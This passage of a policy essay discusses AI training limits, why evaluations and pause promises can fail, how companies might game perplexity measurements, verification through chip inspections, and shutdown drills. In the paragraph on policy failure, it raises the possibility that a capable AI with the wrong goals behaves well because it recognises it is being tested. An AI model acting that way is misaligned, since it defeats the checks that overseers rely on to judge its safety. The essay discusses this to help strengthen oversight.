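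OpenAI's own figures suggest that if the limits were 0.05 apart in pretraining loss, a company would have taken more than two years to get from one to the next at the pace of 2022 to 2025. At the pace since February 2026, it would take about four months. Safety researchers would then have only those four months to finish work they might have expected to take two years.

Tests can also stop working as models improve. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, METR's older set of tasks has mostly become too easy to measure how long a task the best models can complete half the time. When a model finishes nearly everything in a test, you can't tell from its score whether it is slightly above a threshold or far beyond it. Someone has to keep writing harder tests, and a promise that names one test may be out of date within a year.

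Companies have reasons to manipulate the measurement. Under a limit on perplexity, a company could stop the first stage of training early and make up the difference later, as Kaplan fears. It might also measure perplexity on text that its model predicts unusually poorly. An outside body could reduce the second problem by choosing the text and keeping it secret. The rule that lets companies past each limit is even easier to exploit, because there is no agreed way to measure how well people understand an AI.

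The Government Office for Science asks officials to consider what would happen if their policies unexpectedly failed. One example is a system that requires AI to pass checks agreed by governments and leading companies. The checks might fail because nobody can test a general intelligence in every situation where people will use it. A capable AI with the wrong goals might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Using several kinds of evidence, including inspections and reports from employees, makes it less likely that one bad measurement will determine the outcome.

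The hardest failure to prevent is that the people who promise to pause later abandon the promise, which has already happened. A promise to pause is easy to keep until a company is about to reach the threshold and a rival is a month behind. Scenario scrutiny helps here because anyone who tries to write a believable story about that month has to explain why the company would stop. The promise itself is a weak explanation if breaking it carries no penalty and the company can rewrite it.

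A common limit gives a company a better reason to stop, since it loses less if its rivals have to stop too. But it needs a way to know that they have. The shared ceiling in *AI 2040* depends on inspectors who can find nearly all the advanced chips, while under the proposals of November 2026 companies adopt the limits themselves. A law could add inspections and penalties within one country, but it would not bind companies elsewhere, so a worldwide limit would still depend on verification.

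RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* recommends having tools and plans ready before a crisis, but people also need to practice using them. American stock exchanges regularly rehearse their trading halts. Governments could require AI companies to do the same by stopping a large training run on an ordinary day, with an inspector present, and timing how long the shutdown takes.
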